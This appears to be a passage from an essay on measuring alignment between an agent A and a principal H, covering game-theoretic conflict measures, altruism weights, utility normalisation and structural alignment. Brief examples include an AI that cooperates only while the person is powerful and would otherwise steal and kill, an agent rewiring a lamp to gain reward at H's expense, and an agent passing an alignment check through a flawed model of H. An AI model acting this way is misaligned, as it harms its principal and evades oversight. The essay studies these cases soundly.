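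The measures of interests also give conflicting results, because they use different cells of the table. Correlation uses every cell, the total-payoff measure uses only the best cells, and Harth's comparison uses only the cells that H would choose in response to A. For example, the up-and-down game gets the highest possible score from Harth's comparison (1) and from the total-payoff measure (0), but its correlation is negative.

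Harth gave a reason not to infer an agent's interests from its behavior. Suppose an AI and a person can each steal from the other. If the AI steals, it gains 2 and the person loses 10. If the person steals, the AI kills them, so the person never steals and the AI does. If the person becomes as powerful as the AI, whoever steals gains 2 and the other loses 10, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Some theories of rational choice recommend cooperating in it with a player who reasons the same way, and if both follow such a theory, neither steals. The AI then treats the person well only because the person has become more powerful, and it would steal again if the person lost that power.

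A's interests are therefore a better guide than its conduct when H is deciding whether to rely on A in new circumstances. Conduct matters more if H wants to know what A has done for it, and is also easier to observe than A's payoffs.

### Can A be aligned against its own payoffs?

Turner wanted his measure to allow for players who do not maximise their payoffs. In his view, each payoff represents how good an outcome is for a player, who may then choose the best response, the worst one or a random one. In the stag hunt, for example, if H plays stag, one partner might also play stag while another plays hare, which lowers both players' payoffs. Turner thought the first partner was less misaligned with H, although the payoff table is the same for both.

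A commenter called Dagon replied that a player who doesn't try to maximise its payoff isn't playing the game in the table. On this view, the payoffs already include everything the player cares about, so the table determines how aligned the players are, and correlation measures it. gjm agreed that game theorists normally treat payoffs as utilities, citing a book on two-person game theory and a few more general works. If the numbers are instead sums of money, a billionaire may not care about them, an altruist may want to maximise the total, and a malicious player may want the other to get as little as possible. The players' alignment then depends on how they turn money into utility, which the table doesn't show. gjm also noted that in a repeated game, a player may choose hare to punish an earlier choice, with later rounds in mind.

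Turner answered that an agent can have preferences without acting on them perfectly. In some standard models of decision-making, agents are more likely to choose better options but don't always do so. Rohin Shah, another AI alignment researcher, accepted that agents make mistakes but distinguished this from doing the opposite of what one wants. If A always does what is best for H in a constant-sum game, it is unclear what A's supposed utility function means. Shah liked Kosoy's ratio because it does not need A's utility function, but liked it less when assumptions about that function restrict A's strategy.

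If a utility function represents the preferences on which an agent acts, then Dagon, gjm and Shah are right that a consistent cooperator has different utilities from those in the table. Suppose the table shows money, H's utility is its own money, and A's utility is its own money plus k times H's. If H cooperates, A gets 3 + 3k from cooperating and 5 from defecting. If H defects, A gets 5k from cooperating and 1 + k from defecting. A therefore always cooperates if k is above 2/3 and always defects if k is below 1/4. (In between, it cooperates only if H defects.)

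With k = 1, A's utilities for the four cells, row by row, are 6, 5, 5 and 2, and their correlation with H's utilities rises from −0.69 to about 0.39. Much of the apparent conflict between A's interests and its conduct arose because the table omitted A's concern for H.

The example also shows that behavior in a single game reveals little about interests. A always defects whether k = 0 or k = 0.2, so Kosoy's ratio is 0 in both cases, even though A cares about H in the second. Turner's view remains useful when A makes mistakes, because what A does then differs from what it wants.

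### Axelrod's measure of conflict of interest

The political scientist Robert Axelrod studied a similar question in 1967, when he developed an axiomatic measure of conflict of interest. He applied it to politics in his 1970 book *Conflict of Interest*. The measure treats the two players as bargaining. If they don't agree, the result is a known outcome called the *no-agreement point*, and either player can veto any other outcome.

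Each player hopes for the best payoff it could get under the most favourable circumstances. Hausken (2007), in *Stubbornness, Power, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Multiple Equilibria*, calls the combination of these two payoffs the outmost point, which the players usually cannot reach together. If one plots A's payoff against H's, the no-agreement point and the outmost point are opposite corners of a rectangle, which contains all the pairs of payoffs that the players might jointly demand. Axelrod's measure is the fraction of the rectangle that is infeasible:

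c = infeasible area / area of the rectangle

In Hausken's example, the no-agreement point is (1, 2) and the highest payoffs are 6 for A and 5 for H, so the rectangle's area is (6 − 1)(5 − 2) = 15. The players can agree on (4, 3), which A prefers, or on (3, 4), which H prefers. A pair of demands is feasible if one of these agreements meets both. The agreement (4, 3) covers an area of 3 × 1 = 3 and (3, 4) covers 2 × 2 = 4, with an overlap of 2, so the feasible area is 5. The infeasible area is the remaining 10, so c = 10/15 = 2/3.

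The measure c lies between 0 and 1 and treats the players symmetrically. Rescaling either player's payoffs multiplies both areas by the same factor, so c does not change. c is 0 when the players can reach the outermost point, as they can when one agreement is best for both.

If the players can also agree on gambles, c cannot exceed 1/2, because they can then reach every point on the straight line between A's best acceptable outcome and H's, which cuts the rectangle in half. When the players divide a fixed sum of money and neither gets anything if they fail to agree, c is 1/2. In the prisoner's dilemma with mutual defection as the no-agreement point, each player could get at most 13/3 without pushing the other below 1. This makes c 0.4, so by this measure the game has slightly less conflict of interest than dividing money.

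In a strictly constant-sum game, by contrast, no outcome is better for both players than the no-agreement point. The rectangle therefore shrinks to that point, and c is 0/0, so Axelrod's measure also fails at one of Turner's extremes.

### Strategic position

Axelrod thought that, other things being equal, more conflict of interest makes conflictful behaviour more likely. Mohr and Hausken (1996), in *Conflict, interest and strategy*, object that his measure of conflict of interest captures how incompatible the players' preferences are but not their strategic positions, which affect whether they fight. They argue that players with less compatible preferences are not necessarily more inclined to challenge each other.

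Hausken develops the objection for games with two equilibria, where each player prefers a different one. In the example above, suppose (4, 3) and (3, 4) are the equilibria and the players expect nothing better. Each can hold out for its preferred equilibrium or give in, and if both hold out they get (1, 2). The outmost point is now (4, 4), the rectangle's area is 3 × 2 = 6, and only the unit square in the corner at (4, 4) is infeasible, so c falls from 2/3 to 1/6.

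If H's no-agreement payoff rises from 2 to 3, the rectangle shrinks to 3 × 1 and c doubles to 1/3. But H now gets at least 3 by holding out, as much as it would get by giving in. A should therefore expect H to hold out, and A does better by giving in (3) than by holding out as well (1). The players settle on (3, 4) without conflict. Hausken concludes that a measure of conflict should fall, not rise, as a player's loss from failing to agree approaches zero.

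This is convincing when only one player's cost disappears, because the other then has a reason to yield, but less convincing when both costs disappear. If the no-agreement point is (3, 3), neither player loses anything by holding out, and each gains if the other gives in. One would expect both to hold out, yet Hausken's principle puts conflict at its lowest there, while Axelrod's measure is 1.

Mohr and Hausken's alternative uses each player's *risk limit*, the highest probability of disagreement at which the player still prefers holding out to giving in. In the original example, A gets 3 by giving in, 4 by holding out if H gives in, and 1 if both hold out. A's risk limit is therefore (4 − 3)/(4 − 1) = 1/3, and H's is (4 − 3)/(4 − 2) = 1/2.

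The product of these limits is 1/6, which equals Axelrod's c for the game with two equilibria. Unlike the product, the separate limits allow a comparison of the two players. When H's no-agreement payoff rises to 3, H's limit rises to 1 while A's stays at 1/3, which indicates that A is likely to yield. In repeated games, Mohr and Hausken find that players who value future payoffs more are more inclined to challenge each other. According to Hausken, the weaker player in a single round can become the stronger one in a repeated game if it values the future sufficiently more than its opponent does.

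## Comparing how strongly two agents care

In the prisoner's dilemma where A valued its own money plus k times H's, the number k measured how much A cared about H. It had a clear meaning because both players counted their gains in the same currency. A more general definition replaces H's money with H's utility:

U_A = u_A + w·U_H

Here u_A is A's *private utility*, which covers only what A gets for itself, and w is a weight, not the outcome w of earlier examples. A is aligned with H to the degree w.

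### Caring as a weight

If w is positive, U_A rises with U_H as long as A's private utility u_A stays the same. But A can still rank two outcomes in the opposite order from H. Suppose a change raises u_A by 10 and lowers U_H by 4. U_A then changes by 10 − 4w, so A prefers the change whenever w is below 2.5, even though H does not.

Over a finite set of sure outcomes, A keeps all of H's strict preferences if the weight on U_H is large enough. The weight must exceed the ratio of A's private gain to H's loss for every pair of outcomes that u_A and U_H rank in opposite orders. Over all gambles, keeping H's strict preferences requires U_A = aU_H + b, so no weight is large enough unless A's private utility u_A is a multiple of U_H plus a constant.

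The weight also depends on the scale. If we multiply all of H's utilities by 10, H's preferences stay the same, but the change now lowers H's utility by 40, and A forgoes it if w is above 0.25. With a weight of 1, A makes the change on the first scale and forgoes it on the second. So a weight of 1 specifies A's preferences only once the scales of both u_A and U_H are fixed. Rescaling H's utilities does not affect A's rate of exchange, which is the private gain that A would give up to spare H a particular loss, so we must divide w by 10 to describe the same A.

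A weight can therefore describe a single agent's trade-offs. Simon, Saari and Keller (2020) use weights this way in *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models*. They accept that every model of altruism relies on some comparison between people, but their model makes the comparison only within one person's preferences. Such a weight is not enough to establish that one agent cares about H more than another does, because that requires comparing the two agents' private utilities. It is also not enough to establish that A cares about H as much as about itself.

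The definition also needs a restriction on u_A. Without one, any agent can have any weight w, because we can always set u_A = U_A − w·U_H. For example, an A that wants the exact opposite of what H wants can have a weight of 1, since −U_H = −2U_H + U_H. Simon and colleagues restrict u_A by splitting each outcome into what happens to each person and letting each person's private utility depend only on their own part.

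These definitions also require A to measure H's gains as H does. If H values a raise from $20,000 to $30,000 as much as one from $30,000 to $50,000, A must also treat the two raises as equally good for H. Otherwise A would be promoting its own idea of what is good for H.

### When the caring is mutual

Suppose H also cares about A:

U_A = u_A + a·U_H and U_H = u_H + b·U_A

Substituting the second equation into the first gives U_A = u_A + a·u_H + ab·U_A, and therefore

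U_A = (u_A + a·u_H)/(1 − ab)

H's utility has the same form with the roles exchanged. If a = 1 and b = 0.2, the change that gives A a private gain of 10 and H a private loss of 4 raises A's utility by (10 − 4)/0.8 = 7.5 and lowers H's by (4 − 2)/0.8 = 2.5. Both equations hold, since 10 − 2.5 = 7.5 and −4 + 0.2 × 7.5 = −2.5. A and H still disagree about the change, although each cares about the other.

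One can reach the same formula by following the concern back and forth. H's private utility adds a·u_H to A's utility. A's private utility pleases H, and H's pleasure adds ab·u_A to A's utility, and so on. Each round trip multiplies the effect by ab:

U_A = (u_A + a·u_H)(1 + ab + (ab)² + …)

David Bell and Ralph Keeney objected that this counts the same benefit twice, and argued that only private utilities should enter the other person's utility function. Simon and colleagues replied that solving the equations directly avoids the endless process. In the two-agent case, the double counting does not affect A's choices, because the factor 1/(1 − ab) multiplies all of A's utilities by the same positive number. A still gives up the change only if a is above 2.5, whatever b is.

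For positive weights, the product ab must be below 1. If it equals 1, the equations have no solution unless u_A + a·u_H is zero. If it is above 1, the series grows without limit, and the algebraic solution has the wrong sign. In an example from Simon and colleagues, both weights are 2, so U_A = −(u_A + 2u_H)/3, and each person's overall utility falls as their private utility rises.

The condition also rules out cases where each agent insists on sacrificing its own interests for the other. Suppose a change gives A a private gain of G and H a private loss of L. A opposes the change out of concern for H if a is above G/L, and H favours it out of concern for A if b is above L/G. Both can be true only if ab is above 1. Unlike a and b, the product ab can be interpreted without a common unit of utility. Multiplying H's utilities by 10 divides a by 10 and multiplies b by 10, which leaves ab unchanged.

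Simon and colleagues keep the product below 1 by making each person's weights sum to one:

U_A = α·u_A + (1 − α)·U_H and U_H = β·u_H + (1 − β)·U_A

This convention works unless α and β are both zero, but it affects how much A gives up for H. Solving the equations gives A's weight on H's private utility, relative to its own, as (1 − α)β/α. If α is 0.5, this is 1 when H cares only about itself (β = 1) and 0.5 when H cares equally about both agents (β = 0.5). A's relative concern for H's private utility therefore halves when H becomes more altruistic in this way. This makes sense if H now cares less about its own private utility. If H cares about it as much as before and has only added a concern for A, the drop is a side effect of the convention. The two cases cannot be distinguished from the weights alone.

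### Concern that passes through others

Suppose A cares about a colleague with a weight of 0.5, the colleague cares about H with a weight of 0.4, and H cares about neither. Substituting the colleague's utility into A's gives

U_A = u_A + 0.5u_C + 0.2u_H

where u_C is the colleague's private utility. A gives H's private utility a weight of 0.2, the product of the weights along the chain, even if A and H never meet. The colleague's scale cancels out of this product, but A's and H's scales do not. If both weights were negative, the product would still be 0.2, and A would favour its enemy's enemy.

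For any number of agents, let W be the table (matrix) of weights, with one row for each agent. The equations become U = u + WU, and the solution is

U = (I − W)⁻¹u = u + Wu + W²u + …

where I is the identity matrix. The term with W² collects the concern that passes through chains of two steps, and each later term covers chains that are one step longer. Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, studied when such equations give each person a unique utility function over allocations, using the theory of dominant-diagonal matrices. If no weight is negative, the series converges exactly when one can choose units so that each agent's weights on the others sum to less than 1.

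Small weights can add up in a large group. Simon and colleagues describe a volunteer group whose members care about the group's success, which depends partly on how happy they are. Suppose each of ten members gives the group's success a weight of 0.5, and the group's success gives each member's utility a weight of 0.1. Solving the equations gives each member a weight of 0.1 on every other member's private utility, although they care about one another only through the group. With twenty members, the total feedback through the group is 20 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 1, and the equations no longer have a unique solution.

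*Games of Love and Hate* (Ray and Vohra, 2018) studies games in which each player's utility depends only on its own action and the other players' utilities. An outcome is *Pareto-optimal* if no other outcome makes someone better off without making someone else worse off. Ray and Vohra prove that every Nash equilibrium of such a game is Pareto-optimal, provided that utilities depend continuously on one another and the equations relating them always have a unique, bounded solution. The solution must also be unique when some players' utilities are held fixed.

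The result holds even if the players hate each other. With two players and linear utilities, each picks the action that is best for its own private utility, whatever the signs of a and b. Any other pair of actions can only lower the private utilities. If a and b are both −0.5, A could gain from switching to another pair only if H's private loss were at least twice A's, and H could gain only if A's were at least twice H's, so they cannot both gain.

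These equilibria are efficient because of the assumption that an action affects other players only through the utility it gives the player who takes it, not because the players care about one another. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a defector takes something from the other player directly. Ray and Vohra show that one can write the dilemma in their form only by giving up continuity or the unique solution.

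### Adding up utilities

The missing unit causes the same trouble when a third party, such as a machine that serves both players, tries to maximise the sum of their utilities. In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, mutual cooperation has the largest total. Multiplying H's payoffs by 10 changes this:

| Outcome (A, H) | Original total | Total with H's payoffs multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|
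| Both cooperate | 3 + 3 = 6 | 3 + 30 = 33 |
| Only H defects | 0 + 5 = 5 | 0 + 50 = 50 |
| Only A defects | 5 + 0 = 5 | 5 + 0 = 5 |
| Both defect | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 10 = 11 |

Neither player's preferences have changed, but the machine now ranks H exploiting A as the best outcome. This happens for any factor m above 1.5, because the total is 5m when H exploits A and 3 + 3m when both cooperate.

### Equal ranges

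Normalising each utility function before adding them undoes such multiplications. The simplest way is the *zero-one rule*, which gives each agent's worst outcome 0 and its best outcome 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is then worth 0.6 to each player, for a total of 1.2, while one player exploiting the other gives a total of 1. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that no other rule is available if utility represents only strength of preference.

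The rule stipulates that everyone has the same amount at stake between their best and worst outcomes. It therefore treats the two holidaymakers in the Stanford Encyclopedia's example identically, even though one has far more at stake.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, find a further fault. They mainly study a problem of the same form, in which a person unsure which moral theory is true must compare how much is at stake under each. They judge the rules by a principle of *equal say*, under which theories the person finds equally likely should have equal influence on the person's actions.

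In their example, Sophie is 99% confident in a utilitarian theory on which value ranges from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. She can save her family by lying to a murderer at the door. Saving a few people is worth less than a billionth of the utilitarian range, but lying drops her from the top of the other theory's range to the bottom. The zero-one rule therefore forbids the lie, and would still forbid it if her confidence in the second theory were only 0.000001%.

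The rule fails here because it depends only on the two extremes. If a theory sorts almost everything into two classes, permitted and forbidden, many ordinary choices will be between options at opposite ends of its range. Such choices are rare for a theory with a few extreme outcomes and many middling ones. The same would be true of two people with preferences like these.

### Equal variance

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to equalise the *variance*, the average squared distance of an agent's utilities from their mean. To do this, they divide the centred utilities by their standard deviation. The mean-centred Euclidean version of individual alignment does the same, apart from a constant factor. Because the variance depends on every outcome, a theory with two classes of outcomes loses some of its advantage over one with a few extremes.

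The variance rule also gives a theory and its exact inversion equal influence. Two earlier suggestions, which Amartya Sen and Andrew Sepielli made while arguing against the zero-one rule, treat them differently. Sen's is equivalent to equalising the distance between the worst outcome and the mean, and Sepielli's equalises the distance between the mean and the best outcome. If a theory has a few terrible outcomes, both suggestions give either the theory or its inversion far more influence than the other.

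Two other measures of spread also pass these informal tests. But when Cotton-Barratt and colleagues formalize equal say in two ways, only the variance rule follows from reasonable assumptions under both. They tentatively conclude that it is the best of the statistical rules. A collaborator, however, wrote in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that the search for a principled rule had, in a certain sense, failed.

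Both rules depend on which outcomes are on the list. If the only options are the status quo and the change that raises A's utility by 10 and lowers H's by 4, the two agents' stakes are equal. Suppose we add a third option that nobody would choose. In one case, it is a disaster for H, with utility 40 below H's best, and gives A the same utility as the status quo. In the other, it is a disaster for A, with utility 40 below A's best, and gives H the same utility as the change.

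| Third option | Rule | A's gain from the change | H's loss from the change | Larger total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster for H | Equal range | 1.00 | 0.10 | Change |
| Disaster for H | Equal variance | 2.12 | 0.22 | Change |
| Disaster for A | Equal range | 0.25 | 1.00 | Status quo |
| Disaster for A | Equal variance | 0.59 | 2.12 | Status quo |

Under either rule, a disaster on the list shrinks everything else at stake for the agent who would suffer it.

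Normalising separately for each choice can also lead to cycles. With only two options, each rule gives everyone who has a preference the same utility difference between the options, so adding up utilities becomes majority voting. Suppose three people rank three options as p, q, r; q, r, p; and r, p, q. Majorities then prefer p to q, q to r, and r to p.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues avoid this by normalising once, over all the sets of options that the decision-maker might face. The rule then needs a probability for each set, and they propose taking these from the decision-maker's most basic prior beliefs, held before seeing any evidence. When several people are involved, someone has to choose a single prior for all of them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that combining the preferences of people with different beliefs requires a common set of probabilities anyway. This is fair, but the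 weight given to H's preferences then depends partly on somebody's beliefs about which options might arise.

Normalised sums also give people a reason to misreport their preferences. Suppose one person values p, q and r at 1, 0.6 and 0, and another values them at 0.5, 1 and 0. Under the zero-one rule, q has the largest total, 1.6 against 1.5 for p. If the first person claims to value q at only 0.1, p, their favourite, wins. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* shows that every normalisation that always leads to a Pareto-optimal outcome is open to this kind of misreporting, unless it makes one agent a dictator.

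Some of these objections matter less if the aim is fairness. One might want two people to have equal influence precisely because one has far stronger preferences and would otherwise always win. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open whether their rule describes how preferences really compare, corrects for unfair influence, or merely supplies a common scale where none exists. Only in the first case would w measure how strongly A cares about H, since a designer can give two agents equal influence regardless of how strongly each one cares.

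### Ethical weights and bargaining

Harsanyi's 1955 theorem leads to a weighted sum of utilities but doesn't determine the weights, which one could choose on ethical grounds. Suppose a judge decides that A and H should count equally. With the original payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, weights of 1 for A and 1 for H favour mutual cooperation. If we multiply H's payoffs by ten, weights of 1 for A and 0.1 for H give the same weighted sums as before. To know which pair of weights counts the agents equally, the judge must first know which utility numbers represent equal amounts of welfare.

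Harsanyi thought a judge could compare how strongly A and H care by imagining an equal chance of being either one, with that person's tastes as well as circumstances, and asking which outcome would then be best. This produces a rate of exchange between their utilities, because the judge has to compare being A in one outcome with being H in another. But the rate expresses the judge's own preferences. If another judge arrives at a different rate, nothing in A's or H's preferences shows which judge is right.

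Negotiation also produces an exchange rate between two agents' utilities. Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, observed that bargainers have to decide how badly they want things as well as what they want. He accepted a bargain as the value of a game only if some scaling of the utilities makes it both efficient (no other bargain has a larger total) and equitable. For example, suppose A and H can agree on an outcome worth 10 to A and nothing to H, one worth 4 to H and nothing to A, or any gamble between the two, and each gets 0 if they fail to agree. Multiplying H's utilities by 2.5 makes every agreement worth 10 in total, and an even chance of the two outcomes then gives each player 5.

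The rate of 2.5 depends on what the players can obtain. If H's best agreement improved from 4 to 16 on H's own scale, the rate would fall to 0.625, even though H's attitude to everything previously available would not have changed. Such a rate may help predict or recommend a bargain, but it doesn't measure how much either player cares.

### Refusing to compare

Some economists have concluded that nobody can compare utilities between people. Narens and Luce (1983) traced many of these economists' arguments to principles like that of William Stanley Jevons, who saw no way to compare the amount of feeling in one mind with the amount in another. On this view, A should make only *Pareto improvements*, changes that make someone better off and no one worse off.

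The Pareto criterion needs no common unit, but it can seldom rank two outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma, it ranks mutual cooperation above mutual defection, but the three outcomes other than mutual defection are all Pareto-optimal, so it does not rank them against one another. Nor does it settle whether A should gain 10 if H would lose 4, or even 4 million. It also favours the status quo, because making such a change would harm H and reversing it would harm A.

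Even if A refuses to compare its own interests with H's, it may still have to act. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* points out that, if gambles are available, choosing a Pareto-optimal outcome amounts to maximising some sum of normalised utilities, apart from ties. A therefore still acts as if it had weighed the two agents' interests, but nobody has examined the weights.

### Perfect alignment with unequal scales

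*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood) defines *collective alignment*, a measure of how well aligned a group of agents is that accounts for the size of each agent's utilities. It is calculated in three steps.

1. Centre each agent's utilities and find their length mᵢ, as for individual alignment. A longer list means stronger preferences.
2. Add up the centred utilities of all the agents and divide by the sum of their lengths. The result, μ, ranks gambles by the group's total utility.
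3. Measure how far each agent's normalised utility function Uᵢ* is from μ, and average these distances, giving agents with longer lists more weight:

CA = 1 − Σᵢ (mᵢ/Σⱼmⱼ)·m(μ − Uᵢ*)

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player's payoffs have a length of about 3.84, and with the Euclidean norm the collective alignment is 0.08. If we multiply H's payoffs by 10, H gets ten elevenths of the weight. This moves μ close to H's utility function, which raises the collective alignment to 0.70.

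This is deliberate, because Sourbut and colleagues require collective alignment to stay the same only under changes that preserve the ranking by total utility, and multiplying one player's payoffs can change that ranking. They therefore assume that the agents' utilities already have a common unit.

Given such a unit, collective alignment (CA) limits how much the group loses from a conflict of interests. In the prisoner's dilemma, this loss was 4 on Stavrianos and Turner's measure, or 2 per player. For the Euclidean norm, the loss per player is at most the average length times 1 − CA, which is about 3.5 here.

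High collective alignment does not ensure that the agents reach a good outcome. Sourbut and colleagues construct a family of games in which collective alignment approaches 1, and each agent is perfectly aligned with its principal and always plays a best response. Each game has only one equilibrium, yet in the limit the principals lose almost everything at stake. To avoid this, the agents must also be able to cooperate to reach an outcome with higher total utility than their equilibrium.

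Agents that are fully capable, individually and together, maximise the sum of their own utilities. If each is also perfectly aligned with its principal, the outcome is Pareto-optimal for the principals, but it may not maximise their total utility. Sourbut and colleagues can guarantee that maximum only if the ratio of the length of the principal's utility function to that of the agent's is the same for every principal-agent pair.

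Suppose two principals have the original payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma. The first principal's agent has the same utilities as its principal, and the second's has utilities ten times as large as its principal's. Both agents score 1 for individual alignment because the measure ignores scale. Together the agents maximise a total in which the second principal counts ten times as much, so the second principal exploits the first, and the principals get 0 and 5 instead of 3 each.

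The loss can be larger. If the second agent's utilities were 100 times its principal's and exploitation gave that principal only 3.1, the agents would still choose it, because the sum of their utilities would rise from 303 to 310. The principals' total would fall from 6 to 3.1. A principal could therefore gain by inflating its agent's utilities. Sourbut and colleagues note that one can read the sizes of the agents' utilities as a notion of fairness, which selects one of the Pareto-optimal outcomes. For the agents to select the right one, their utility scales must match the principals', which requires a way to compare the principals' utilities.

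### Weighting conflict across a population

*Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues) replaces utility functions with goals. Each agent, human or machine, has at most one goal in each *problem area*, such as grocery shopping. The probability that two goals are incompatible is c, and an agent with no goal in an area conflicts with no other agent there. Misalignment in an area is the probability that two different agents, picked at random, have incompatible goals.

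If all the goals exclude one another, the formula is

M = Σ 2·n_g·n_g′ / (n(n − 1))

where n is the number of agents, n_g is the number with goal g, and the sum covers each pair of different goals once. Ten agents who are split five to five score 50/90, about 0.56, while a split of nine to one gives 18/90 = 0.2.

To cover several areas, Kierans and colleagues add importance weights. Each agent gives each area a weight between 0, the least it can care, and 1, the most. The overall score is

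M = (1/|P|) Σ_p [average over pairs i, j of c_p(i, j)·√(w_i,p·w_j,p)]

where P is the set of areas and p is one of them. The square root is the geometric mean of the two agents' weights, so a conflict counts for nothing if either agent doesn't care about the area. If one agent gives the area a weight of 1 and the other 0.04, the conflict counts for 0.2 of its full value.

Two agents can be aligned in one area and misaligned in another. The formula measures alignment in each area separately before averaging. But because it is symmetric, it does not show which agent has more to lose.

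Kierans and colleagues ran five sets of simulations. With random, mutually exclusive goals and full weights, misalignment settled at (k − 1)/k as the population grew, where k is the number of goals per area. Two goals give 0.5 and five give 0.8, however many areas there are. Small, evenly divided groups score higher, and two agents with incompatible goals score 1. Misalignment was highest when the goals had equal numbers of supporters, and it fell as one goal became dominant. When areas differed in their level of conflict, the overall score depended only on the average level. In an area with two goals, setting the weight to zero for everyone who held one of them removed all misalignment from that area, but this lowered the overall score less when there were more areas.

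All these results follow from the formula. The simulations confirm that the score behaves as intended, but they do not test whether it predicts how much real agents will obstruct one another.

The first case study concerns a shop's recommender system, with three agents: the customer, the retailer and the system. For groceries, the weights are 0.8, 0.9 and 1, and each pair has a conflict of 0.1. The score is therefore

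0.1 × (√0.72 + √0.8 + √0.9)/3 ≈ 0.09

For household goods, the customer wants to avoid impulse buying, while the system tries to maximise the value of the purchase. The conflict is 0.9 between the customer and the system, 0.5 between the customer and the retailer, and 0.3 between the retailer and the system. With weights of 0.6, 0.7 and 1, the score is 0.42, and the average over both areas is 0.26.

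Kierans and colleagues chose these weights and conflict levels themselves, and the result depends on them. If the customer gave the same concern about impulse buying a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.6, the household score would fall from 0.42 to 0.32. Measuring how strongly each agent cares on a scale from the least to the most that agent can care is a version of the zero-one rule, which assumes that this maximum is the same for every agent.

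The second case study is a driving simulation in which an autonomous vehicle meets an unexpected pedestrian. It covers eight areas, from hitting the pedestrian to driving at an unsuitable speed. Kierans and colleagues take the vehicle's weights from the simulator's penalties and estimate the pedestrian's weights themselves. Both agents want to avoid every kind of incident, but the researchers assume the two may conflict over how to do so. They then simulate 1,000 agents, varying the proportions of vehicles and pedestrians.

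Even with the conflict set to its maximum of 1, the formula gives a misalignment of only about 0.11 in an evenly mixed population, compared with 0.5 if every weight were 1. The collision with the pedestrian, where the weights are 0.5 and 0.99, scores about 0.35 by itself, but the average also includes seven areas the pedestrian cares little about. Adding more such areas would lower the score further without making the pedestrian safer.

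## Agents that describe the world differently, and tests of alignment

All the measures so far compare A and H over one list of outcomes, variables or problem areas that both agents recognise. A passenger and a self-driving car may not share such a list. The passenger cares about arriving safely and comfortably, while the car registers speeds, distances and gaps between vehicles. Someone has to connect the two descriptions before they can meaningfully compare the agents' rankings.

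### Connecting what A senses to what H wants

Shapiro and Schachter (2002), in *User-agent value alignment*, studied a version of the principal-agent problem, in which a principal wants an agent with different values to serve the principal's aims. In their version, the two also lack a common problem frame because the agent is a machine with a limited range of percepts and actions. They identified necessary conditions for trust between the two and proved by construction that it is always possible to create them.

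Shapiro and Gervasio, in *Adaptive Interfaces for Value-Driven Agents*, describe two alignment conditions. Under *structural alignment*, A can affect H's utility only through features that A also cares about. Under *functional alignment*, A always chooses the action that H prefers. If A is structurally aligned, designers can make it functionally aligned by adjusting the numbers in its reward function.

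Suppose H values the outcomes w, x, y and z at 0, 4, 4 and 10, and A cannot observe the outcome directly, only whether a lamp is on. When the lamp is on, the outcome is equally likely to be x or z, so H's expected utility is 7. When it is off, the outcome is equally likely to be w or y, so H's expected utility is 2. The designers set A's reward to 7 for "on" and 2 for "off". An action that turns the lamp on 80% of the time then has an expected reward of 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 2 = 6, which is also H's expected utility. The two numbers match for every action that affects the outcome only through the lamp, so A ranks these actions as H does.

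Now suppose A can also wire the lamp to a battery, which keeps it on but leads to w. A gets a reward of 7 and H gets 0. Structural alignment fails because A can now affect H in a way that the lamp's state does not reflect. The designers can restore structural alignment by adding the wiring to A's features and setting the reward for a rewired lamp to 0. The construction always works because the features can, if necessary, include everything A does and observes.

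This last resort takes a lot of work, because H has to supply an expected utility for each situation that A can perceive. The simulated car in Shapiro and Gervasio's experiments has six basic actions. If it had only ten yes-or-no observations, H would have to assess 6 × 1,024 = 6,144 combinations. Good surrogate features, such as the time to impact with the car ahead as a stand-in for danger, reduce the number. Shapiro and Gervasio also planned to draw on programs that learn a user's preferences from the user's choices, such as their scheduling assistant for hazardous-material incidents.

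Shapiro and Schachter call the result the "be all you can be" guarantee. H knows before deploying an aligned agent that it will do everything it can to maximise H's utility, though how much it can do is a separate matter. Their distinctions let the principal rank the expected quality of an agent's behaviour, and the lamp example shows why both alignment and perception matter to this ranking. Suppose the four outcomes are equally likely, and A can either accept the unknown outcome or exchange it for y.

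- An aligned A that cannot see the lamp always accepts, and H gets 4.5 on average.
- An aligned A that sees the lamp exchanges only when it is off, and H gets 5.5.
- A misaligned A that sees the lamp and exchanges only when it is on gives H 3.

Extra information never makes an aligned agent worse for H in expectation, since the agent could ignore it, but it can make a misaligned agent worse.

### Whose beliefs A should use

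The rewards of 7 and 2 reflect H's beliefs about what the lamp indicates. If those beliefs are wrong, following these rewards will lead A to pursue the wrong thing, even if A has better information.

Letting A use its own beliefs has a drawback too. *Policy Alignment*, a post on an AI alignment forum, argues that an A that learns H's utility function and maximises it may not be perfectly aligned with H. In the post's example, a box contains either $10 or $1,000, and A can take all of the money or half. A reliable predictor put in $1,000 if it expected A to take half, and $10 otherwise. A can work out what is in the box, so taking everything always looks better to it. The predictor foresees this, and A gets $10. H, who cannot work this out, would expect $500 from an A that takes half and $10 from one that takes everything. An A that used H's expectations would take half and get $500.

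Both versions of A want as much money as possible, so the example shows that sharing H's utilities is not enough to make A choose the policy H would choose. It does not show that A should always defer to H's beliefs. In the lamp example, deferring passes H's mistakes on to A.

### When each agent has only a model of the other

Worley's first two statements compare rankings over a shared set of options. Statement 3 has the same form, but its options are thoughts, so beliefs, actions and outcomes all become options of one kind. He then observed that A and H cannot have the same thoughts, and that each knows the other's options only through its own model of them.

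Statement 4 therefore uses A's model of H. Write x ≼_A/H y if, in A's model, H finds y at least as good as x. A is aligned with H if, for all x and y in the model,

x ≼_A/H y implies x ≼_A y

H's actual preferences do not appear in this condition, so A can satisfy it by having a poor model of H. The spiked agent, whose favourite outcome is H's worst, w, passes if its model of H leaves w out or treats it as H's favourite. An agent that wants the exact opposite of what H wants passes if it believes that H shares its preferences. Worley recognised that A could trivially align itself in this way, and that H could not check the condition because only A has access to A's model and preferences.

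Statement 5 keeps this condition and adds one about H's model of A:

x ≼_H/A y implies x ≼_H y

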